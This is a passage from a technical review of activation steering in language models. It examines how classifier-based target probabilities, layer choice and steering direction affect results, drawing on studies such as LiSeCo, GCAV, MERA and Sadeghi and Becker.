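| Halved | 2.5 | −1.6 | −2.48 |
| Original | 5 | −1.6 | −2.04 |
| Doubled | 10 | −1.6 | −1.82 |

The activation is 1.6 units from the boundary under all three classifiers, but the distance it has to move past the boundary differs. That extra distance is the size of the target logit divided by ||w||, so it is 0.88 for the halved classifier, 0.44 for the original and 0.22 for the doubled one. At a target of 0.5, the target logit is zero, so the extra distance is zero for all three.

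The original classifier gives a score of 0.25 to the point that the doubled classifier scores at 0.1. The doubled classifier would need a target of about 0.012 to produce the same shift as the original.

Training often leaves the length of w almost arbitrary. If a flat boundary separates the training examples perfectly, scaling up its w and b keeps every prediction correct and makes it more confident, which always improves the fit. No finite weights are best, so they grow until the fitting program stops. As they grow, the extra distance past the boundary needed to reach a target probability shrinks towards zero, so targets of 0.1 and 0.001 produce nearly the same shift. GCAV's classifiers can usually separate their training examples perfectly because they have far more weights than examples.

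The standard remedy is regularisation, which penalises long weight vectors to stop them growing without limit. However, the person training the classifier chooses the size of the penalty. A heavier penalty makes w shorter (and can slightly change its direction), so reaching the same target requires a longer push past the boundary. A target of 0.1 may therefore mean a much stronger intervention in one study than in another.

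ICLR Blogposts' *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* describes two classifiers for French, both with high test accuracy. One was trained on English prompts with an added request about the language of the reply, and the other on prompts translated into French. The target was the probability of English, so lower targets steered more strongly towards French. The best target was about 25% for the first classifier and about 10% for the second. The classifiers' directions may differ as well as their probability scales, but either way a user couldn't have used the same target for both.

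A classifier's output can still be useful for setting steering strength when it is a poor estimate of probability. LiSeCo's language probes for Llama and Mistral had 4,096 weights and about 1,600 training sentences, so their data were almost certainly separable, which tends to make a probe's probabilities unreliable. Even so, LiSeCo controlled language better than it controlled its other tasks.

The simplest way to correct the scale with held-out examples is to divide all the logits by a single number, chosen so that the probabilities match the observed frequencies. This makes the probabilities accurate for activations that the model produces without steering. A steered activation may be unlike any of those, so even a well-calibrated classifier can be wrong about it.

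### Steering as a shift in the model's log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, model the behaviour instead of the probe's score. They start from the idea that a model has something like a degree of belief in a concept, such as a persona it might adopt. Examples in the prompt act as evidence for the concept. Steering changes the prior, meaning how probable the concept was before any evidence. If the concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, a step along that direction adds the same amount to the log-odds for every input. Their full model is

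ln(P/(1 − P)) = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here P is the probability that the model behaves in line with the concept, and b is the log-odds without examples or steering. The multiplier m is the coefficient on the mean difference, and a is the effect of each unit of m. N is the number of examples in the prompt, and γ and α describe how quickly their effect adds up.

The first prediction is that behaviour responds to steering along an S-shaped curve, so the same push changes a behaviour's probability more when it starts near 0.5 than when it starts near 0 or 1. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, a behaviour with a probability of 0.02 rises to 0.13, one at 0.50 rises to 0.88, and one at 0.98 rises only to 0.997.

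The model also predicts that the effects of steering and examples on the log-odds add together, so steering changes the number of examples needed to make the behaviour more likely than not. With made-up values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, that number is 36 without steering. Steering that adds 2 to the log-odds cuts it to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 raises it to 64. Near this threshold, a small change in steering or in the number of examples can change the behaviour suddenly.

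Bigelow and colleagues tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five personas such as narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the prompts contained up to 128 in-character example answers. After fitting the four constants, they predicted the model's average behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the number of examples at the tipping point.

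These tests used fixed multiples of the mean difference, but the same reasoning suggests why LiSeCo's text moves with the target without matching it. Suppose that one unit of movement along the CAV changes the classifier's logit by ||w|| and the log-odds of the behaviour by a. If the classifier's logit starts at s and the behaviour's log-odds start at L, then steering to a target logit s0 takes the behaviour to

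L + (a/||w||)·(s0 − s)

If a is positive, a lower target always makes the behaviour less likely. But the behaviour reaches the target probability for every input only if L equals s and a equals ||w||, and training the classifier does not ensure that a equals ||w||.

For example, suppose L and s are both 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95, and a is half of ||w||. Steering the classifier to a target of 0.1 then lowers the probability of the behaviour only to 0.60, and even a target of 0.005 leaves it at 0.24. This example is simplified, because LiSeCo steers many layers at once and the slope a could change along the way.

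The log-odds account held only for multipliers between −3 and 3 for some personas and between −1.5 and 1.5 for others. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. The equation also fits averages over many questions better than it fits individual answers, which is a drawback for methods that try to set the right strength for each input.

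### Choosing the target by its results

If the classifier's probability is an unreliable guide to behaviour, one solution is to measure the behaviour and choose the target that works. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025) do this in *To Steer or Not to Steer?* with a method called MERA (Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention). MERA is designed to reduce a model's mistakes on tasks with known answers, such as spam detection or multiple-choice questions.

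The method has three steps:

1. For each training question, store the model's activations and its error, defined as 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. At each layer, fit a linear probe that predicts the error from the activation.
2. Choose a threshold for the predicted error. Whenever a prediction is above the threshold, apply the smallest shift that brings it down to the threshold, using the same closed form as LiSeCo.
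3. Try several thresholds on a separate set of questions, called the calibration set, and measure how much each one changes the model's actual accuracy. Keep the best threshold if its improvement is large enough. If none is, don't steer at all.

(The compact version of the formula in the paper takes a maximum where it needs a minimum. Read literally, it would leave high predicted errors alone and raise low ones to the threshold. The case-by-case version is correct.)

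The last step matters most here because MERA tests a predicted error of 0.3 as one possible setting, without assuming that the real error will be 0.3. It compares the accuracy at that setting with the accuracy at others. The same approach would remove the problem of scale in concept classifiers. The doubled classifier at a target of 0.012 gives the same shifts as the original at 0.1, so a fine enough search based on measured behaviour would find the same shifts with either classifier.

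To count as large enough, an improvement has to exceed a margin that allows for luck. For K thresholds, N calibration questions and a permitted failure rate of δ, the margin is

√(ln(2K/δ)/(2N))

Hedström and colleagues use a grid of ten intervals (K = 10) and a failure rate of 1%. The margin is then about 6 percentage points for 1,000 questions and 12 points for 250. Small calibration sets will therefore make MERA abstain often, even when steering would help a little. The formula includes K because the best of many thresholds can look good by chance.

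The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. The derivation assumes that each question contributes a number between 0 and 1. But a change in accuracy can also be −1, when steering makes a correct answer wrong, and the inequality gives a margin twice as large for that wider range. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the stated 99%, and it covers only average accuracy on new questions from the same source as the calibration set.

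Abstention seems to be common on hard tasks. On professional-level questions from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams, accuracy didn't change for five of the six models. Hedström and colleagues regard this as a strength because the method can detect tasks it can't improve. They also warn that a threshold tuned for one task may harm a model's other abilities, which the calibration step doesn't measure.

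MERA needs labelled examples of the outcome, which are easy to get for multiple-choice questions and harder to get for open-ended writing. Hedström and colleagues think it could extend to toxicity but did not test this. For open-ended writing, the equivalent procedure would be to generate text at several target probabilities, have a scorer or human readers rate it, and keep the target with the best results.

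### Errors that a probe detects but steering doesn't correct

Calibration can find the best steering strength for a direction, but some directions don't work well at any strength. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, found this with medical exam questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question ten times with step-by-step reasoning. If at least six of the answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking". The model usually answers these questions correctly, so its errors look like good candidates for steering.

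A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other kinds of error with 71.6% accuracy. This is modestly better than always guessing "other", which would be 66.7% accurate, and the probe identified only 34% of the overthinking cases. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers was more accurate, at 81.5%.

Liu then tried 29 kinds of fixed steering, mostly on 1,273 new questions, with various directions, strengths and layers. None reliably improved accuracy. Steering with directions specific to each type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. In three settings that Liu examined more closely, steering changed between 38% and 56% of the answers, but where it was the same for all questions or aimed at overthinking, it made at least twice as many correct answers wrong as it corrected.

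One likely reason is that the overthinking direction isn't separate from the rest of the model's reasoning. About 88% of it overlapped with a general direction that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Steering along that general direction on every question lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

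Besides fixed strengths, Liu tried a version that used the probe to control the steering. It brought no significant improvement, though with only 300 questions the test could have missed a gain of a few points. Stronger evidence against taking the strength from the probe is that the probe's confidence about a question had almost no correlation with the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002), and such a method relies on that connection. Liu didn't test the minimal shift itself, so the evidence against it is indirect.

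Just before the model began its answer, a probe for overthinking had a balanced accuracy of only 54.4%, where chance is 50%. The signal mostly develops while the model is reasoning, so a steering strength calculated from the prompt alone would be based on little of it.

A weak probe isn't the whole explanation. In a clinical triage study by Basu and colleagues (2026), which Liu cites, a model's activations distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, yet four interventions failed to make use of that information. Liu's code wasn't simply broken either, because the same program raised refusals from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50 borderline requests, although pushing in the opposite direction didn't lower them. A small neural network that learned a non-linear change to the activations did slightly better on the medical questions, gaining 2.8 points by correcting 140 answers and spoiling 104.

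The probe was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. When Liu used a correctness probe to discard the least reliable 40% of answers, accuracy on the rest rose by 5.5 points, to 72.3%.

MERA's better results on simple tasks don't necessarily conflict with this. In the log-odds account, steering changes the prior. That could help a model that outputs "yes" or "spam" too often, because the same correction is right for many inputs. But changing the prior can't supply evidence that one patient has a particular disease. Hedström and colleagues saw their largest gains on tasks with two possible answers, such as spam detection, which fits this account, but they did not test whether the gains came from correcting a bias towards one answer.

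### Styles and short answers

The type of concept also matters. The ICLR Blogposts experiments used the same calculation as GCAV, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 50 positive and 50 negative training prompts. Steering worked well for qualities that run through a whole reply: French, a childish tone, fairy-tale style, jokes, or a tendency to include Python code. It failed for several short, specific requests, including giving the model a new name, adding a particular symbol to the answer, repeating every word twice, and remembering that 9.11 is less than 9.8. No target probability produced a clear change for these requests, although their classifiers all had high test accuracy.

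The training data for these classifiers may be partly responsible. Prompts in one class included the request and prompts in the other didn't, so a classifier can reach high accuracy by detecting that a prompt contains an extra request, without finding a direction that makes the model carry it out.

The experiments also showed that the first few tokens of a steered reply often kept their original style. A long reply can still change style later, but a short factual answer may end before the change appears.

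Steering against the concept worked better than steering toward it. When the prompt explicitly asked for the symbol or the repeated words, steering against the concept stopped the model from complying, while CAVs for other concepts did not. The directions therefore did affect the model's behaviour, but steering toward a concept couldn't make the model produce it without a request in the prompt.

Arabic was an intermediate case. Steering sometimes made the model answer English prompts in Arabic, but a stricter target did not always help. In some cases a mild target produced Arabic while a stricter one produced Indonesian, Spanish, Italian or Russian. These findings come from individual replies rather than counts over a large test set, so they are better evidence that such failures happen than of how often they do.

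## Which layers should be steered, and does classifier accuracy show which?

A target probability determines how far to push at a given layer, but not which layers to push at. A 32-layer model has more than four billion possible combinations of layers, so researchers rely on shortcuts:

- Rank the layers by how accurately their concept classifiers label new examples, and steer the best ones. GCAV takes this approach.
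- Steer every layer whose classifier scores above a cut-off. In-Distribution Steering uses an F1 score of 0.7.
- Steer every layer from the point where accuracy stops rising. LiSeCo does this from about layer 8.
- Try several choices, generate text with each, and keep the one with the best results.

The first three are easy to apply because the classifiers already exist and testing them requires no generated text. All three are based on the assumption that steering works best at the layers where classifiers detect the concept most accurately.

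### GCAV's six groups of layers

Zhang and colleagues checked this assumption for sentiment, using Llama-2-7b-chat and GCAV-Output. They measured each layer's classifier accuracy on additional test data. They then steered six groups of layers in turn (0–5, 5–10, 10–15, 15–20, 20–25 and 25–30) and recorded how often the model continued a negative film review positively. Success peaked after layer 10 and then declined, and they describe accuracy as following the same pattern. But in their chart's caption, they claim agreement only after layer 5, which excludes the first group.

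That leaves five success rates for one concept in one model. They aren't independent tests, because neighbouring layers have similar activations. If accuracy and success both peak around the middle of a model for separate reasons, they will be high at the same layers whether or not one predicts the other. A rule to steer from about a third of the way up the model, regardless of accuracy, would have fitted these results just as well.

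The same target probability can lead to shifts of very different lengths at different layers, as in Gao and colleagues' tests, so one group of layers may do better than another partly because its classifiers produce larger strengths rather than because of its position.

### Reading a concept and changing the output

A classifier shows that an activation contains information about a concept, but steering works only if later layers respond when that information changes. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays in the sum, so a classifier can easily detect information after the layers that use it have run. For instance, if a model's answer is determined in layers 12 to 16, a classifier at layer 25 may still detect whether the answer is true, but steering at layer 25 is too late to change it.

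In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured both probing and steering at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. They studied two concepts: truthfulness, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA questions, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews. They used AUROC to measure how well a linear direction separated the two classes. AUROC is the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

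They then pushed the activations along the mean difference by 10% of their length, or 1% in Gemma. For truthfulness, the steering effect is the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best wrong one. For sentiment, it is the change in the log-odds that the next word is positive rather than negative.

In Llama, layers 10 and 20 separated true answers from false ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.946 and 0.948. The steering effect was 0.455 at layer 10 and only 0.065 at layer 20. At layer 28 the AUROC was still 0.937, but the effect had dropped to 0.011.

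For sentiment, by contrast, the steering effect levelled off about halfway through Llama, while in Qwen it was largest at the last layer tested. This may be because the sentiment measure is based only on the next word. Steering near the end of the model can raise the scores of positive words almost directly, whereas preferring a true answer to a false one probably depends on processing in earlier layers.

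The table compares the layer where AUROC was highest with the layer where steering had the largest effect. Gemma has 48 layers and the other two models have 32.

| Concept and model | Layer with highest AUROC | Effect there | Layer with largest effect | Effect there | Share of largest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 14 (AUROC 0.960) | 0.333 | 10 (AUROC 0.946) | 0.455 | 73% |
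| Truthfulness, Qwen | 16 (0.966) | 0.562 | 14 (0.961) | 0.600 | 94% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 24 (0.971) | 0.381 | 21 (0.968) | 0.561 | 68% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 14 (0.980) | 0.849 | 28 (0.964) | 1.135 | 75% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 18 (0.967) | 1.050 | 28 (0.955) | 1.359 | 77% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 21 (0.978) | 0.732 | 24 (0.977) | 0.967 | 76% |

The layer with the highest AUROC was never the best one to steer, but it always gave at least two-thirds of the largest effect. Fixing a layer in advance is simpler and worked about as well. Sadeghi and Becker did this for their main experiments, using a layer about 44% of the way up the model. Over the six rows, that layer gives 78% of the largest effect on average, while the layer with the highest AUROC gives 77%.

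For sentiment, picking at random among the tested layers from three-eighths of the depth upward would average 76%, the same as choosing by AUROC. Choosing by AUROC did help with truthfulness, where a random choice would average only 42%. Both separation and steering for truthfulness were best near the middle layers.

These comparisons are rough, because a push of the same relative size disturbs unrelated text more at some layers than at others. For truthfulness in Llama, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence in next-word probabilities on neutral sentences was 0.0004 at layer 4 and 0.0062 at layer 28. The pushes also followed the mean difference rather than the direction with the best AUROC. Other directions narrowed some of the gaps between layers but didn't close them. On one half of the held-out questions, a better direction raised the truthfulness effect at Qwen's layer 20 from 0.125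 to 0.302, about half of the mean difference's effect at layer 14.

### Accuracy hardly varies over most of the model

AUROC adds so little because it barely changes between layers after the early ones. From three-eighths of the depth upward, it varied by at most 0.04 between layers for any model and concept. This includes a third concept, whether the model gives no correct answer to a factual question in six attempts. Averaged over the three concepts, AUROC at the layer Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance was within 0.004 of AUROC at the best layer in every model. The 95% confidence intervals for AUROC at these two layers overlapped in all nine combinations of model and concept.

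Ranking layers strictly by AUROC can lead to very different choices of layer because of these tiny differences. For the third concept in Llama, the highest AUROC was 0.921 at layer 28, near the end of the model, compared with 0.915 at layer 14, in the middle. Sadeghi and Becker steered this concept only at the layer they had fixed in advance, so their results don't show whether steering at layer 28 instead of layer 14 would help.

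Their test sets contained 2,938 answers and 1,000 reviews. GCAV's training sets have only about 100 pairs of prompts, and a test set of that size is too small to detect such small differences. With 200 test prompts and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Some of this error is common to all layers, because every classifier labels the same prompts, but a lead of one point is still a difference of only two prompts. LiSeCo's language probes were almost perfect in the middle layers, so their accuracy gives hardly any basis for ranking those layers.

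The large differences are in the early layers. In Gemma, the AUROC for truthfulness rose from 0.821 at layer 6 to 0.968 at layer 21, and the steering effect rose from 0.014 to 0.561. So accuracy is more useful for ruling out early layers than for choosing among the rest.

### Using a cut-off instead of a ranking

A cut-off uses accuracy in roughly this way. Vogels and colleagues steer every layer whose F1 score is above 0.7. F1 combines precision, the share of positive labels that are correct, with recall, the share of positive examples that the classifier finds:

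F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

They use the mean difference itself as the classifier instead of training a separate probe, so the score measures how well the two groups separate along the steering direction.

An F1 score of 0.7 is a low threshold. If half the examples are positive, a classifier that labels everything positive scores 0.67, and if 60% are positive, it scores 0.75. Vogels and colleagues also compute F1 on the same examples that produced the mean difference, which inflates the score. With 500 examples per group and 4,096 dimensions, the mean difference would classify about 98% of its own examples correctly even if the activations were noise spread equally in all directions. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but computing F1 on held-out examples would avoid it.

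They tried other cut-offs on Gemma-2-2B with five datasets, measuring the net share of unwanted answers that steering corrected. Performance began to decline when the cut-off passed about 0.8, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-9B. They attribute the decline to steering too rarely. If only the highest-scoring layers mattered, a stricter cut-off should have kept most of the benefit, so the number of steered layers probably matters too. But the measure ignores text quality, so it can't show how much steering the weaker layers degrades the text.

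Sadeghi and Becker's results also include a clear counterexample to using this kind of separation to predict steerability. At layer 21 of Gemma-3-12B, the mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.596 for truthfulness and 0.631 for sentiment. Yet steering along it at that layer had the largest effect of any layer tested for truthfulness, and about three-quarters of the largest effect for sentiment. Activations within each group vary so much along this direction that the groups overlap, even though their averages differ. A cut-off based on the mean difference could easily have excluded this layer. A classifier that allowed for the variation within each group reached an AUROC of 0.968 for truthfulness there.

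### One layer or many

Cheng and Amo Alonso compared steering one layer at a time with steering several at once, using LiSeCo to move text from English to Spanish. Each cell in the table gives the average probability that the output was Spanish, followed by the output's perplexity.

| Layers steered | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2b | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.437 / 10.6 | 0.456 / 10.2 | 0.467 / 16.2 |
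| Middle only | 0.783 / 9.0 | 0.456 / 11.1 | 0.574 / 8.6 |
| Last only | 0.400 / 8.6 | 0.446 / 10.6 | 0.416 / 7.8 |
| All before layer 8 | 0.803 / 14.1 | 0.456 / 10.7 | 0.763 / 19.5 |
| Layer 8 onward | 0.987 / 11.0 | 0.919 / 10.6 | 0.988 / 11.8 |
| All | 0.987 / 21.5 | 0.964 / 10.4 | 0.975 / 41.8 |

Half of the prompts in the language test set were already in Spanish. If the ablation used the same mix, a score of about 0.45 means steering changed almost nothing. Seven of the nine single-layer results are close to that score.

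Steering from layer 8 onward worked much better than steering any single layer. Adding the earlier layers nearly doubled Llama's perplexity and more than tripled Mistral's, without producing more Spanish. Cheng and Amo Alonso advise against steering the first layers, which they suggest are still building a representation of what the input means. But steering all of Gemma's layers gave more Spanish and slightly lower perplexity than starting at layer 8.

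The experiment supports steering many layers, but it gives little evidence about where to start. Cheng and Amo Alonso chose layer 8 because accuracy appeared to level off there, although they also describe it as converging at around layers 10 to 15. They didn't test starting at layer 4 or layer 12. They also compared steering 24 of Llama's layers with steering its first 8, so the number of layers may explain part of the advantage. They say the results carried over to other domains, but they give figures only for language, the task with the most accurate probes.

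### How the total shift grows

With a fixed coefficient, the total shift is proportional to the number of steered layers, so 24 shifts of 2 units add up to 48. When the program recalculates the strength at each layer, the total depends on how much of each shift's effect carries over to the next layer.

Suppose that without steering, the logit at every layer would be 8 above the target, and that each unit of movement against the CAV lowers it by 4. The first steered layer then needs a shift of 2 units. The other 23 layers could need very different amounts:

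- If the whole effect carries over, they already meet the target and need no shift. The total is 2 units.
- If each layer restores a quarter of the original gap, each needs another 0.5 units. The total is 13.5.
- If the classifiers' directions are all at right angles, earlier shifts don't lower the later logits, so each layer needs the full 2 units. The total is 48, the same as with the fixed coefficient.

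Even in the last case, the activation wouldn't end up 48 units away from its original value. If the layers passed all the shifts on unchanged, shifts at right angles to each other would combine to 2√24, or about 9.8 units, while fixed shifts in the same direction would combine to 48.

The recalculated shifts don't always seem to shrink. Vogels and colleagues applied MERA's formula along the mean difference in Gemma-2-2B and plotted the steering factors for one harmful request. The factors stayed large through successive layers, and the reply broke down into repeated fragments.

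Adding an early layer can matter more than adding a late one. When the effects of steering carry over to later layers, the first steered layer gets the full shift and the later ones correct only what remains. Starting earlier therefore applies the largest shift where the classifier is usually less accurate and where activations have smaller norms, so a shift of the same size changes them more. This may partly explain why perplexity rose in Llama and Mistral when LiSeCo steered every layer.

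It also limits what single-layer tests can show. A layer tested alone has to produce the whole effect, but in a group it may need only a small correction or none, so the best single layers don't necessarily make the best group.

### Choosing layers by attention

A layer's accuracy also depends on which token's activation the classifier reads. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) found that this choice can determine whether steering works at all. They tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, fields of expertise and love of particular places. For each concept, they ran 400 statements through Llama-3.1-8B, half of them with a prefix that activated the concept, such as an instruction to speak as someone afraid of marriage.

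All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which mark the start of the model's reply. When the researchers took activations from the first of these tokens, they could steer 74.5% of the fears, but with the third token they could steer only 10.3%. For moods, the third token worked better, at 99.0% compared with 72.5% for the first. A layer may therefore seem impossible to steer only because its direction came from the wrong token.

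Davarmanesh and colleagues choose the token separately at each layer. For each of the four tokens, they add up its attention weights on the prefix, which measure how strongly the layer uses the prefix when updating that token. They pick the token with the highest total on any prompt. This raised the average success rate to 78.2%, from 49.3% with the third token, the choice in earlier work. The best fixed token for each class of concept would have averaged 73.5%, so most of the gain doesn't require varying the token by layer.

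They also use attention to choose the layers, steering only those where a permutation test finds significantly high attention to the prefix. This test compares a measurement with the values that random shuffling produces, to check whether chance could explain it. They replace the yes-or-no training labels with attention values too. The full method steers about 95% of the concepts, up from 78%, but the new labels may account for part of the rise.

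Attention has one advantage over accuracy as a guide. Information from the prefix can reach a later token only through attention, so high attention weights indicate the layers where the concept is likely to arrive, while a classifier may keep detecting it in every layer after that. But like accuracy, attention to the prefix doesn't show that later layers use the information. Choosing layers by attention also requires prompts with a separate prefix, so it can't be applied directly to collections of labelled text such as LiSeCo's toxic comments. And because Davarmanesh and colleagues steer with fixed coefficients, their success rates may not carry over to minimal shifts.

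### Searching on generated text

Layers can also be chosen directly, by generating text with each choice and scoring the results. Cheng and Amo Alonso did this for their Activation Addition baseline. They tried layers 6, 15 and 24 with six coefficients from 0.01 to 15, and found that layer 15 with a coefficient of 1 worked best.

For methods that calculate the strength, the search would cover target probabilities instead of coefficients. It would need to vary the target and the layers together, because a target that suits one set of layers may steer too strongly at another. Even if the search considers only ranges of consecutive layers, a 32-layer model has 528 of them. Testing each range with five targets gives 2,640 settings, and generating 100 replies of 100 tokens for each setting would take about 26 million tokens. Testing six groups of layers like GCAV's with the same five targets would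 take only 300,000.

Classifier accuracy can narrow the search by excluding early layers where it is clearly lower. Among the remaining layers, a coarse search over a few ranges is likely to be more informative than a finer ranking by accuracy, because it measures both how strongly the concept appears in the text and the quality of the text.

The computation needed to test many settings is a bigger obstacle than the risk that the best one looks good by luck. Under MERA's formula for its safety margin, going from 10 settings to 2,640 widens the margin by only about a third. The final success rate should still be measured on prompts not used in the search.

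## Is the classifier's own direction the best one to push along?

GCAV and LiSeCo both push activations along the classifier's weight vector, w, because this direction changes the classifier's output fastest. But w is trained only to separate two groups of activations, while steering aims to change the text the model generates. The difference between the two groups' means, the usual direction for fixed-coefficient steering, often detects a concept less accurately than w but changes the text more.

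### What the classifier discounts

Suppose activations with and without a concept differ along two axes. On the first axis, the two groups' averages are far apart, but each group varies so widely that they overlap a lot. On the second axis, the averages are close together, but each group varies so little that they overlap less. A good classifier will rely mostly on the second axis.

The Fisher discriminant makes this precise. Let Δμ be the mean difference and Σ the within-class covariance, a matrix that records how much activations in the same group vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. Then

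w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ

If the axes vary independently, this divides each entry of the mean difference by the variance on that axis. The resulting score has the largest possible variance between the groups relative to the variance within them. When both groups are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no other score separates them better, and logistic regression approaches the same direction as the training set grows.

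For example, if the within-class variances are 4 and 0.04 and the mean difference is (2, 0.4), the Fisher discriminant is w = (2/4, 0.4/0.04) = (0.5, 10). The second axis gets 20 times the weight of the first, although the class means are only a fifth as far apart along it.

The smallest shift that raises the logit by 4 is 4w/||w||², or about (0.02, 0.40). It covers the whole gap between the groups on the second axis but only 1% of the gap on the first. Raising the logit by 4 along the mean difference takes a shift of (1.6, 0.32), which covers 80% of the gap on both axes.

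The classifier gives the two shifted activations the same probability, but the model's output depends on which axis the later layers use. The minimal shift does almost nothing if they use the first axis, but if they use the second, it works slightly better than the mean difference and is only a quarter as long. When it isn't known which axis they use, the mean difference is the safer choice because it moves every weighted sum of the two entries by 80% of the gap between its class means.

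### The strength along any direction

A calculated strength doesn't require pushing along w. Moving an activation by ε along a unit direction d changes the logit by ε·(w·d), so

ε = (required logit change)/(w·d)

When d is the CAV, w·d equals ||w|| and the formula reduces to the earlier one. For any other direction w·d is smaller, so the shift has to be longer. In the example, the mean difference lies about 76 degrees from w, so the shift along it is 1.63 units long instead of 0.40. If d is nearly perpendicular to w, the formula gives very large strengths.

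Whether the shift along the mean difference is longer than the minimal shift depends on the units of length. In the example, the standard deviations on the two axes are 2 and 0.2. Measured in standard deviations, the minimal shift is (0.01, 2.0), with a length of 2.0, and the shift along the mean difference is (0.8, 1.6), which is shorter, with a length of 1.79.

This holds in general. Let s be the shift, and measure it in units of the data's covariance by writing u = Σ^(−1/2)s. The logit changes by

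w·s = (Σ^(1/2)w)·u

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the shortest u that achieves a given change is parallel to Σ^(1/2)w. Converting back to the original units multiplies u by Σ^(1/2), so s is parallel to Σw. For the Fisher discriminant, Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ, so the smallest shift in covariance units is along the mean difference. For a classifier with other weights, the smallest shift is still along Σw, but that may not be the direction of the mean difference.

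Neither measure of distance is correct by definition. Using covariance units assumes that large changes do little harm along axes where a model's activations already vary a lot, and this assumption has to be tested on real models.

### Detection and steering at equal side effects

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole range of directions between the two extremes. They used the same three models and the same two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment, as in their comparison of layers. Their directions follow the formula

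d ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, so λ is a constant added to the variance on every axis. A small λ leaves the discount for variable axes in place. A very large λ swamps the differences between axes, and d approaches the mean difference. Some λ is necessary in any case, because Σ has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. They tried 13 values, from a thousandth of the average within-class variance to a thousand times that variance, plus the mean difference itself.

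A stronger push tends to change everything more, so a direction could score better simply by disturbing the model more. The comparison therefore used strengths at which each direction changed next-word probabilities on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

Detection was best with λ at about one to three times the average variance in all six combinations of model and concept. The AUROC was then 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest with λ at 10 to 316 times the average variance, where the direction is much closer to the mean difference. The table gives the steering effect at three values of λ, as a percentage of the mean difference's effect. The last column repeats the first value of λ in a control experiment with matching texts for detection and steering.

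| Concept and model | λ = 1 × average variance | λ = 10 × | λ = 100 × | λ = 1 ×, matching texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, Llama | 21% | 74% | 100% | 29% |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 25% | 80% | 112% | 19% |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 64% | 107% | 103% | 130% |
| Sentiment, Llama | 76% | 121% | 129% | 22% |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 79% | 142% | 151% | 34% |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 100% | 127% | 116% | 54% |

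The direction that best detects truthfulness is a weak one for steering, especially in Llama and Qwen. No direction clearly beat the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker chose the best direction on half of the held-out questions and tested it on the other half, the largest gain was 9.6%, just under the 10% they had required in advance.

In the first sentiment test, by contrast, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two did 27% to 56% better on new reviews. But the directions came from the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words, followed by "Overall, the experience was". When the directions also came from the steering prompt, the in-between directions lost their advantage in Llama and Gemma, and in Qwen it shrank to 31%.

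In the control, the direction at λ = 1 unexpectedly beat the mean difference for truthfulness in Gemma, mainly because removing an instruction from the prompt had cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering direction was still closer to the mean difference than the best detector was.

That ordering is the robust finding. In a coarser sweep with six directions per layer, Sadeghi and Becker found that it held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. In four of the 59, the ranges of near-best directions for detection and steering overlapped. The ordering also held when they rotated activations instead of adding to them, in the four cases where the rotation was strong enough to compare. The 60 combinations are far from independent, since they come from three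 models, neighbouring layers and one dataset per concept.

The exact best direction is much less stable. For truthfulness, the mean difference was about as good as any other direction at the layers chosen in advance, but in-between directions passed the 10% test at two other layers of Llama, six of Qwen and one of Gemma. Finding the best direction for a particular task would require a search.

A simple model, in which only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behaviour, explains most of the pattern. The cosine between the mean difference and the direction at λ = 1 was between 0.25 and 0.46, so under this model most of a push along the λ = 1 direction doesn't change the behaviour. That direction disturbs neutral text less per unit of length, but at equal side effects this allows a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long, which isn't enough to compensate. The predicted and measured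 effects had correlations of 0.91 to 1.00 over the 14 directions. The model underestimates the effects of the in-between directions for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, so some of the rest of the push must also change the behaviour there.

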